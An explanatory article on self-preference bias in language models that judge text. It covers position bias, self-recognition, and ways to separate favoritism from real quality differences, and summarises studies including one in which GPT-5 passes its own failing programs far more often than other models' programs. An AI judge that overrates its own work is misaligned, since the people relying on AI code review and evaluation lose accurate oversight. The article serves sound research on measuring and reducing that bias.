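# Self-preference bias when language models evaluate their own or related outputs

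## What is self-preference in a language model that judges text?

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to rate its own output more favorably than it deserves. The bias matters because language models now grade, rank and approve much of what language models produce. Researchers call a model in this role a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". LLM stands for "large language model", the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

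### Where developers use model judges

The practice took hold because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks in MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for testing chatbots. People can mark the post, but that takes time and money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a strong model instead. GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

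That figure overstates the judges' reliability a little, because some agreement happens by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and corrected for this. An agreement rate of 85% on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language models that judge text moved from benchmarks and leaderboards into training. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model's answers are scored and the model is adjusted to score higher. Judges also select machine-written examples for the next training set. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) adds self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft, and constitutional AI,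 a training method in which the model's criticism follows a written list of principles.

Code review is the most visible use of model judges at AI companies. OpenAI uses it because coding systems produce more code than people can check thoroughly, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) at OpenAI, and that the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar system that runs on nearly every pull request at the company, where code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. That reviewer leaves comments but cannot approve or block a change, according to Anthropic's help page *Set up Code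 Review for Claude Code*. By contrast, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system in which a separate agent approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions.

### How a judge delivers a verdict

Pairwise comparison is one of the three main formats for judging. The judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One answer keeps repeating a phrase about increasing the money supply. GPT-4 picked the other answer, which discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred.

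In direct scoring, the judge sees one piece of work and gives it a number. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 read a news article and a summary of it, then rate the summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Direct scoring takes less compute than comparing two answers, but it can miss small differences between good ones.

In rubric grading, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several listed criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas" or "the program passes this test". Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that this format is becoming more common in benchmarks and training. Some criteria are less mechanical. For example, HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots, has 48,562 criteria, including some about tone.

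A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When a model judges two texts, A and B, its final answer shows only which one it chose, but the probabilities also show how strongly it preferred that text. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) would give A a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. *G-Eval* treats number grades in a similar way. It multiplies each possible grade by its probability and adds the results, so a judge that puts 0.5 on a 2 and 0.5 on a 3 yields 2.5. Without this step, judges give whole-number grades, often the same one, and many of the texts they grade end up tied.

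The same probabilities can measure how familiar a finished text is to a model. Feed the text through the model, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average over the whole text. The usual form of the result is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token) over all N tokens )

Text has low perplexity for a model when the model can easily predict it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model had faced ten equally likely choices at each step. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model because the model generated it from tokens to which it assigned high probabilities.

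### Position bias and the swapped order

Any test of self-preference must first account for position bias, a judge's cruder tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%; Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75%. This test was harsh because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart, but Panickssery and colleagues found the same bias with summaries by different authors. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and GPT-3.5 58%, while Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did so 89% of the time, which means its verdicts depended mostly on position.

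If a judge favors whichever answer comes first, and an experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, the result would look like self-preference. The standard fix is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders.

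Newer judges are more consistent, though not uniformly. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts favoring the first-placed answer was from one half. On MT-Bench, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and was 0.083 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. They also counted reversals for 16 judges. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of items in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

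The task matters as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), where judges compared summaries, the order of the summaries changed its verdict on 908 pairs. On 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second, and on one it chose whichever came first.

Swapping the order of the answers also has drawbacks. Suppose a judge strongly prefers whichever answer comes first and has only a weak sense of quality. It picks the first answer in both orders, so the results average to a tie and the judge appears to have no sense of quality. *OSCAR* (2026) found that, after averaging, Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to differences in quality was 54% of its value when the analysis modeled position separately. On a test set built to mislead judges, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by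 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Rubrics and number scales don't require the judge to choose between two answers, but they still list score options and criteria in some order, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines position bias in those lists.

### Self-preference and self-recognition

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output more favorably than the output's quality warrants, and more favorably than comparable work by others. A judge that picks its own answer because the answer is better isn't biased, and one that overrates everyone's work is merely lenient. To determine what an output deserves, a researcher needs a reference verdict, an outside standard such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether code does what it should), a human label or the vote of uninvolved models. The effect can also be reversed. Wataoka and colleagues measured eight judges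 against human votes and found three that undervalued their own answers.

Self-recognition is a model's measured ability to tell its own text from text written by others. Panickssery and colleagues tested it by showing a model two summaries and asking which one it had written, or by showing it one summary and asking whether it had written it, with a yes or no answer.

In both terms, "self" means only that the same underlying model did the writing and the judging, usually in separate runs with different prompts. Panickssery and colleagues say they use the word empirically, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. A model could score perfectly on a recognition test without being self-aware.

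Self-preference and self-recognition can each occur without the other. Wataoka and colleagues give the case of a user who asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer explains that a language model cannot see the user's surroundings, then lists some items. GPT-3.5's answer just lists them. The human voter preferred the plain list, while GPT-4, as judge, chose its own answer. The prompt did not tell GPT-4 which model wrote which answer, and it could have reached this verdict without identifying its own. A model trained to write such disclaimers may well score them as good practice, whoever wrote them. A judge would show recognition without preference if it correctly identified the answer with the disclaimer as its own but rated the plain list as better.

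A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describes an even simpler case, in which a model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and is then asked to mark its answer. To mark it, the model in effect answers the question again, and it will tend to give the same answer, as a person would if asked on two different days.

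There is some evidence that real judges can prefer their own text without recognizing it. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, its average confidence that it had written its own summaries was about 0.04, lower than the 0.20 it gave to summaries by Llama 2. It still showed signs of scoring its own summaries higher. This evidence is imperfect because GPT-4 recognized its own summaries much better when it had two texts to compare. Separate experiments are needed to test whether recognition causes the preference.

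### The observations of 2023

Researchers began to suspect language-model judges of bias soon after they started using them. In March 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *G-Eval* that a GPT-4 judge gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even in the group where human readers had preferred the writers' summaries. GPT-4 had not written the summaries, so this was not quite self-preference. The human preference was also uncertain, because the readers barely agreed with one another. The team called the study preliminary and suggested that a model might use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it grades.

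Zheng and colleagues gave the effect its first common name, "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, in June 2023. They compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 favored itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The judges also favored some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled study would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Panickssery and colleagues later listed the paper among those that first recognized the tendency, although it had not claimed to establish that the tendency existed.

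Koo, Lee and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2023, reported in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Sixteen models answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs, with the models' names hidden. GPT-4 chose its own answer at a rate of 0.78 and ChatGPT at 0.58. Random choice would give 0.24, which is below 0.5 presumably because each pair was judged in both orders. Koo and colleagues called this preference "egocentric bias". But some of the other models had only a few billion parameters, so a fair judge would also have picked GPT-4's answers most of the time. Koo and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers may have been better too. They found little difference between models in how closely their answers resembled a reference answer, but that resemblance is a weak measure of quality.

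*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, November 2023) studied an older kind of automatic grader, which doesn't write a verdict. It scores a summary by the probability that its underlying model assigns to the words, roughly the inverse of perplexity. The paper ran 20 such graders on summaries from the same families of models. The graders tended to inflate the scores of summaries written by their own underlying model, especially when they had no human-written reference summary for comparison. This bias is almost built in, because a model tends to write text that it assigns high probability, and the grader gives such text a high score. The result therefore doesn't show whether a judge like GPT-4, which reads instructions and explains its verdict, has a similar bias.

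Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. A strong model that keeps choosing its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better, a question Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise in the title of their paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* A judge that cannot solve a problem may also grade every answer to it unreliably, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, accounted for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90% of the measured effect. It is still unclear how much of the remaining effect is favoritism.

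## How can favoritism be told apart from sound judgment?

A judge that keeps choosing its own answers may simply write better ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, and their average score for its answers was only 0.02 points lower than its own on a scale from 0 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the other judges did, but those answers were weak enough that it still ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers. The score gaps therefore suggest more favoritism in Qwen than in Opus, despite Opus's higher win rate.

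A reference verdict can tell such cases apart, and it is easiest to obtain when the task has an answer key.

### Tasks with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a program can check: 500 math problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and the Python exercises in MBPP+. Their 11 judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Some earlier studies had given each judge a different set of opponents, which made the judges hard to compare.

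The main measurements included only questions on which one answer was right and the other was wrong, so a judge's choice of its own answer could be marked as correct or incorrect.

Models that did better on a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across math, MMLU and code. They were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 on math, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on code. These models were usually right when they chose their own answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, such choices were correct 97% of the time on math, 84% on MMLU and 85% on code.

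Those percentages are weaker evidence against bias than they seem, because they depend heavily on the opponent. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right 96% of the time against the small Gemma-2-2B but only 45% against GPT-4o. A model that gave the better answer in 95% of its comparisons could vote for itself every time, without reading either answer, and be right 95% of the time.

The more telling measurement covers only the questions that the judge got wrong and its opponent got right. There, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on math, 73% on MMLU and 63% on code. For the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 33%, 30% and 44%. So the stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to stand by the ones they made, especially on math and MMLU. (Reasoning step by step before the verdict lowered these rates.)

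The 86% average calls for some caution because it weights all seven opponents equally, including weak ones that can rarely have beaten Qwen. The rate was 100% against five opponents, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

### Tasks without an answer key

For open-ended work, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with the votes of three uninvolved models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its measure, the DBG score, is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three models give them. The study used 500 items from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval (open-ended requests), a set of German texts to translate into English, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

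The reasoning behind the score starts from a simple model of how a judge chooses. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let b be the judge's bias toward its own. Then:

probability that the judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. An unbiased judge would pick the answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score estimates the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), so an answer's quality no longer counts as bias.

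The subtraction can change the conclusion, as it did when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged the same pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, and the reference models gave it 54.5%, so if the reference models were right, Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would instead suggest that Qwen favors itself.

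The DBG score still depends on the difference in quality between the two answers. Suppose the bias b is 0.4. When the answers are equally good, the bias raises the judge's chance of picking its own from 50% to about 60%. When the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the chance only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A judge with the same bias throughout can therefore have a high DBG score against one opponent and a low one against another, which is one reason to test judges on pairs of equal quality.

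The score's accuracy also depends on the reference verdict. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The people gave the larger model a win rate of 63%, and the reference models gave it 66%. On individual pairs, though, people and reference models agreed only 74% of the time. Some of the disagreements canceled out in the average, but they might not always do so. Even the 3-point gap between the win rates is larger than some of the biases in the study, such as the 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

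A reference vote can also hide self-preference if the judge's own family takes part. Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own answers fail, then divided this by its rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, their reference was a majority vote of five models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Against that vote, gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 1.00. When they removed its family from the vote, the ratio rose to 1.26.

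Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues had all eight judges assess the same answers, so differences between judges can't come from the quality of the answers, but they can still come from how strict each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Ansari and colleagues therefore rely mainly on ranks, because a judge's overall strictness doesn't affect how it orders the answers. Opus also ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.97 places, although it gave them nearly the same scores.

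*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific agents, removes the effect of a judge's strictness by comparing two gaps in scores. Suppose a judge gives its own work an average of 80 and other models' work an average of 70, a gap of 10. The other judges give the same work averages of 77 and 72, a gap of 5. The judge's excess is the difference between the two gaps, or 5 points. This excess would stay the same if the judge took another 10 points off every score.

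Both methods treat the other judges as the standard, but those judges can share a mistake. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. A judge less influenced by length might therefore look biased only because it differed from the others. A blinded review by physicians could help settle such cases, but it was incomplete when the paper appeared.

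### Unearned wins and missed wins

A net score such as DBG combines two kinds of error that partly cancel. Roytburg and colleagues separate them with a short formula:

bias = (1 − Acc) × (rate of choosing oneself when one should lose) − Acc × (1 − rate of choosing oneself when one should win)

Acc is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer should win. The first term is credit that the answer received but did not deserve, and the second is credit that it deserved but did not receive.

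Suppose a judge's own answer is the better one on 70 of 100 questions, so Acc is 0.7. On the 30 questions where its answer is worse, it still chooses that answer 40% of the time, which makes 12 unearned wins. On the other 70, it chooses its own answer 90% of the time, which makes 7 missed wins. The judge therefore gives itself 75 wins instead of 70, a net bias of 12 − 7, or 5 points.

If the judge misses 12 of its deserved wins instead of 7, its net bias falls to zero, even though it still picks its own answer 12 times when that answer should have lost. The two kinds of error offset each other when the purpose is to rank models on a leaderboard, but not when the judge is approving code, because rejecting a good program doesn't fix a bad one that was approved. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on how often a judge chooses its own answer when it should lose. Chen, Wei and colleagues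 had measured essentially the same rate, while Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the net bias.

This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two earlier studies. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. In their tests against Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models are more likely to favor their own answers when those answers are wrong. Both can be true, because a larger model produces fewer worse answers that it could wrongly favor.

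Random guessing could also explain the 41.7 points more simply. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random chooses itself half the time, whether it should win or lose, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. A weak model that deserves to win only 8% of its comparisons would then have a net bias of 42 points without favoring itself.

### When the judge cannot judge

The coin-tossing judge is an extreme case of a second confound, question difficulty, which a reference verdict does not remove. A judge can give itself unearned credit only on questions where its own answer was wrong or inferior, and these tend to be hard for it. On such questions, it might choose a wrong answer over a right one regardless of where the wrong answer came from.

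Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with someone else's. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's answer, according to the reference verdict.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that opponent's answer. This model is the proxy.
3. Have the judge compare the proxy's losing answer with the opponent's winning one, in both orders, and record the probability it gives to the proxy's answer. If several proxies qualify, average them.
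4. Subtract this from the probability the judge gave to its own losing answer.

Whatever remains is the extra support the judge gives to its own bad answers compared with another model's bad answers. In the running example, the judge chose its own losing answers 40% of the time. If it also chooses the proxies' losing answers 36% of the time, only 4 of those 40 percentage points reflect self-preference. The judge would have given about 11 of the 12 unearned wins to another model's bad answers too.

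The team applied the test to four earlier studies, including both Chen studies and the summarization experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. The reruns covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table gives some of the results for answers that should have lost.

| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own losing answer | Left after subtracting the proxy result | Losing answers |
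|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points | 873 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
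| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSum summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points | 114 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSum summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 points | 173 |

The first row fits the coin-toss explanation almost exactly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the highest DBG score in its series, gave its own losing answers a probability of 49.8% and other models' losing answers almost the same probability. Among the eight judges on AlpacaEval, it had the highest rate of unearned credit before the correction, and Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest. After the correction, Qwen2.5-32B had the second-highest remainder, so the uncorrected rates were a misleading guide to which judges favored themselves.

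In the proxy test, the judges' uncertainty accounts for about 90% of the measured self-preference. The paper's abstract and body describe this result differently. The abstract gives 89.6% as the share of self-preference covered by the examples that stay statistically significant, which could mean that most of the effect survives. The body gives it as the share explained by uncertainty, with only 10.4% exceeding the baseline. The individual results support the body's version, with an average reduction of about 90% across the 50 combinations of judge and task outside summarization. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also cites the finding in this sense and adds that the cause of the remainder is still contested.

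The average reduction of 90% gives a judge with 20 losing answers the same weight as one with 2,000. It also includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favors other models' bad answers over its own. For Qwen2.5-72B, the reduction was only 60% to 69% on math, MMLU and code, so 31% to 40% of its unearned credit remained on these tasks.

Larger models generally have a larger remainder, but not always. Among the Qwen judges on MMLU, it rose with every step in size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. On math, however, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had none, and on AlpacaEval the largest remainder, 22.9 points, was for Gemma-2-9B, one of the smaller judges.

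Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judges' uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when a judge splits its probability evenly between two answers and zero when it is certain. On questions the judge had gotten wrong, its entropy was similar whether it was assessing its own answer or a proxy's (the correlation was 0.85). They take this as further evidence that hard questions cause the uncertainty. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out favoritism, because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own bad answer a probability of 80% and the proxy's bad answer 20% has the same entropy in both cases.

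### Are the two wrong answers comparable?

One objection to the proxy test is that two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, the judge answered B, and the proxy answered D. When the judge later compares the two answers, it may work through the question again, arrive at B again, and choose the answer that says B. It would have chosen B whoever wrote it, but the test would count the choice as self-preference.

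Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so the two responses differed in reasoning and wording but not in conclusion. They also ran a check with only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy, in case the usual proxies were much better or worse at the task than the judge. They averaged the results over math, MMLU and code.

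Qwen2.5-72B's remainder persisted in both checks but shrank, from 12.8 points with all proxies to 7.9 points under each of the stricter rules, so part of its apparent self-preference was probably a preference for a particular wrong answer. The evidence for the next-strongest cases is weaker. Qwen2.5-32B's remainder persisted when the wrong answers matched (11.8 points), but with the two closest proxies it fell to 3.9 points, with an equally large standard error. Llama-3.3-70B's remainder rose to 13.5 points in the first check but fell to 2.1 in the second, which is also within the margin of error.

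For the other judges, the results vary more between methods than Roytburg and colleagues suggest. They report that two models changed sign, but their table shows four, with values of up to about 7 points. The table's averages also don't always fit the main results. Gemma-2-27B, for example, has a small positive remainder on each of the three tasks in the main results but a negative average in the table. The checks support the general finding that most of the effect disappears and some of it remains in the strongest Qwen model, but they don't justify reading much into a remainder of a few points.

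If a judge favors its whole model family, a proxy from that family would raise the baseline and hide some of the bias. A further check excluded such proxies, which made little difference.

Findings on open-ended tasks are harder to defend because there is no answer letter to match, and the reference verdict itself comes from models. The three reference models for the AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness data agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.68. The reference verdict also establishes that two answers were both worse than a third, but not by how much. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future studies use detailed rubrics and human labels.

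The negative results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seriously challenge the original finding of self-preference, because they come from the kind of summaries on which Panickssery and colleagues first reported it. But they are hard to interpret, because GPT-4's proxies were newer large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4 gave the proxies' losing summaries an average probability of about 67%, so it tended to rate them above the summaries preferred by GPT-5, which supplied the reference verdicts. Perhaps the proxies' summaries lost narrowly while GPT-4's own lost badly. In that case GPT-4 had good reason to prefer the proxies' summaries, and the negative values don't mean that it undervalues its own work. Even so, the values show that GPT-4's votes for its own losing summaries aren't proof of favoritism.

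### The same test on newer judges

Most of the judges in these experiments are small or old by current standards. Pombal and colleagues encountered the same confound with newer judges and reached a different conclusion for at least one of them.

In one study, 12 models judged whether programs written for problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, would pass a series of tests. Running the programs gave the correct verdicts. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but it wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own programs failed. That is about 20 times the average rate of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models.

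GPT-5 was also the best programmer in the group, so its mistakes may have been subtler and harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues found that better programmers' mistakes are generally harder to catch. They rated the difficulty of judging each program by how often the 12 judges together were right about its tests. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs on which the judges were right less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest programmers.

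If difficulty fully explained GPT-5's ratio, the ratio should fall to about 1 among programs that are equally hard to judge. It fell only to about 14 among the harder programs and 7 among somewhat easier ones. In the easiest group reported, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures. Difficulty explained more of gpt-oss-120b's ratio, which dropped from 6.0 overall to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two harder groups but stayed higher in the easier ones. Qwen3 235B showed no clear self-preference.

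A second comparison comes closer to the proxy test. Pombal and colleagues took only the tests that GPT-5's program and another strong model's program had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ratio was 7.1 for gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 for Qwen3 235B. At a ratio of 5.5, GPT-5's pass rate for the other model's failures is 1/5.5, or 18%, of its pass rate for its own. At 12.3, it is 8%. With the other model's rate as the baseline, the baseline explains less than a fifth of self-preference here, compared with about 90% in the older judges studied by Roytburg and colleagues.

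The formats differ, since GPT-5 assessed one program at a time, without a correct alternative to compare it with. The published error margins are also probably too narrow, because they treat each test as a separate observation. The benchmark has 177 problems with an average of 32 tests each, so a small number of faulty programs could account for most of GPT-5's 337 failures.

The comparison also doesn't establish why GPT-5 passed its own bad code. GPT-5 may have misread a problem when it wrote the program, then misread it the same way when it judged the program, so the code looked correct. Roytburg and colleagues restricted their comparison to matching wrong answers, but Pombal and colleagues did not restrict theirs to programs with the same bug, and two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. For someone relying on GPT-5 to check its own code, a repeated misreading does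 the same damage as favoritism, but it would need a different remedy because hiding the author's identity cannot correct a misunderstanding of the problem.

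## How strong is self-preference in recent models?

Measurements of self-preference in recent models differ in size and sometimes in direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 20 models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 undervalued its own answers. Pombal and colleagues had the same model grade programs, and it wrongly passed its own failing programs 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. In Anthropic's tests, it was the least biased of four Claude models. These results can all be true because each group defined bias differently.

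### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues had the 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the chat version of GPT-5, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.25) and Kimi-K2-Thinking (9.375) both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

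Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if the model repeated it after the swap. The score is a difference between two rates:

score = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − baseline

For the baseline, the judge compares pairs of equally good answers written by two other models. One answer in each pair is the target, and the baseline is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target whichever answer is shown first.

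| Judge | Picks itself in both orders | Baseline | Score | Accuracy on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | +0.181 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 | 85% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 | 85% |
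| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.510 | 0.415 | +0.095 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.504 | 0.415 | +0.090 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 | 85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.030 | 0.082 | −0.052 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 55% |
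| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 51% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest.

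When Yang and colleagues resampled the 100 requests, the 95% intervals for both extremes excluded zero, at 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat and −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude. Neither sign changed when the team required identical average scores or allowed gaps of up to 0.75. The paper's breakdowns by type of task are less reliable than its pooled scores. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking on text generation, one table gives 0.86 and another gives 0.336.

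Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality. When the two reference models scored the same answer, they differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that counts as a tie. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, many of which were deliberately chosen to be close. With scores this noisy, a model that usually writes better answers probably wrote the better one in many of the "tied" pairs, and would be right to choose it. This could account for part of LongCat's score, since its answers were good on average, but it can't explain Claude's score, because Claude's answers were also good.

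### A baseline that cannot remove taste

As defined, Yang and colleagues' baseline cannot remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though they intend it to. Each answer in an outside pair serves once as the target, so a judge that consistently prefers one answer adds one success and one failure to the count. The baseline is therefore about half the share of outside pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its preferences. It would be 0.5 for a judge whose verdict never changed with the order.

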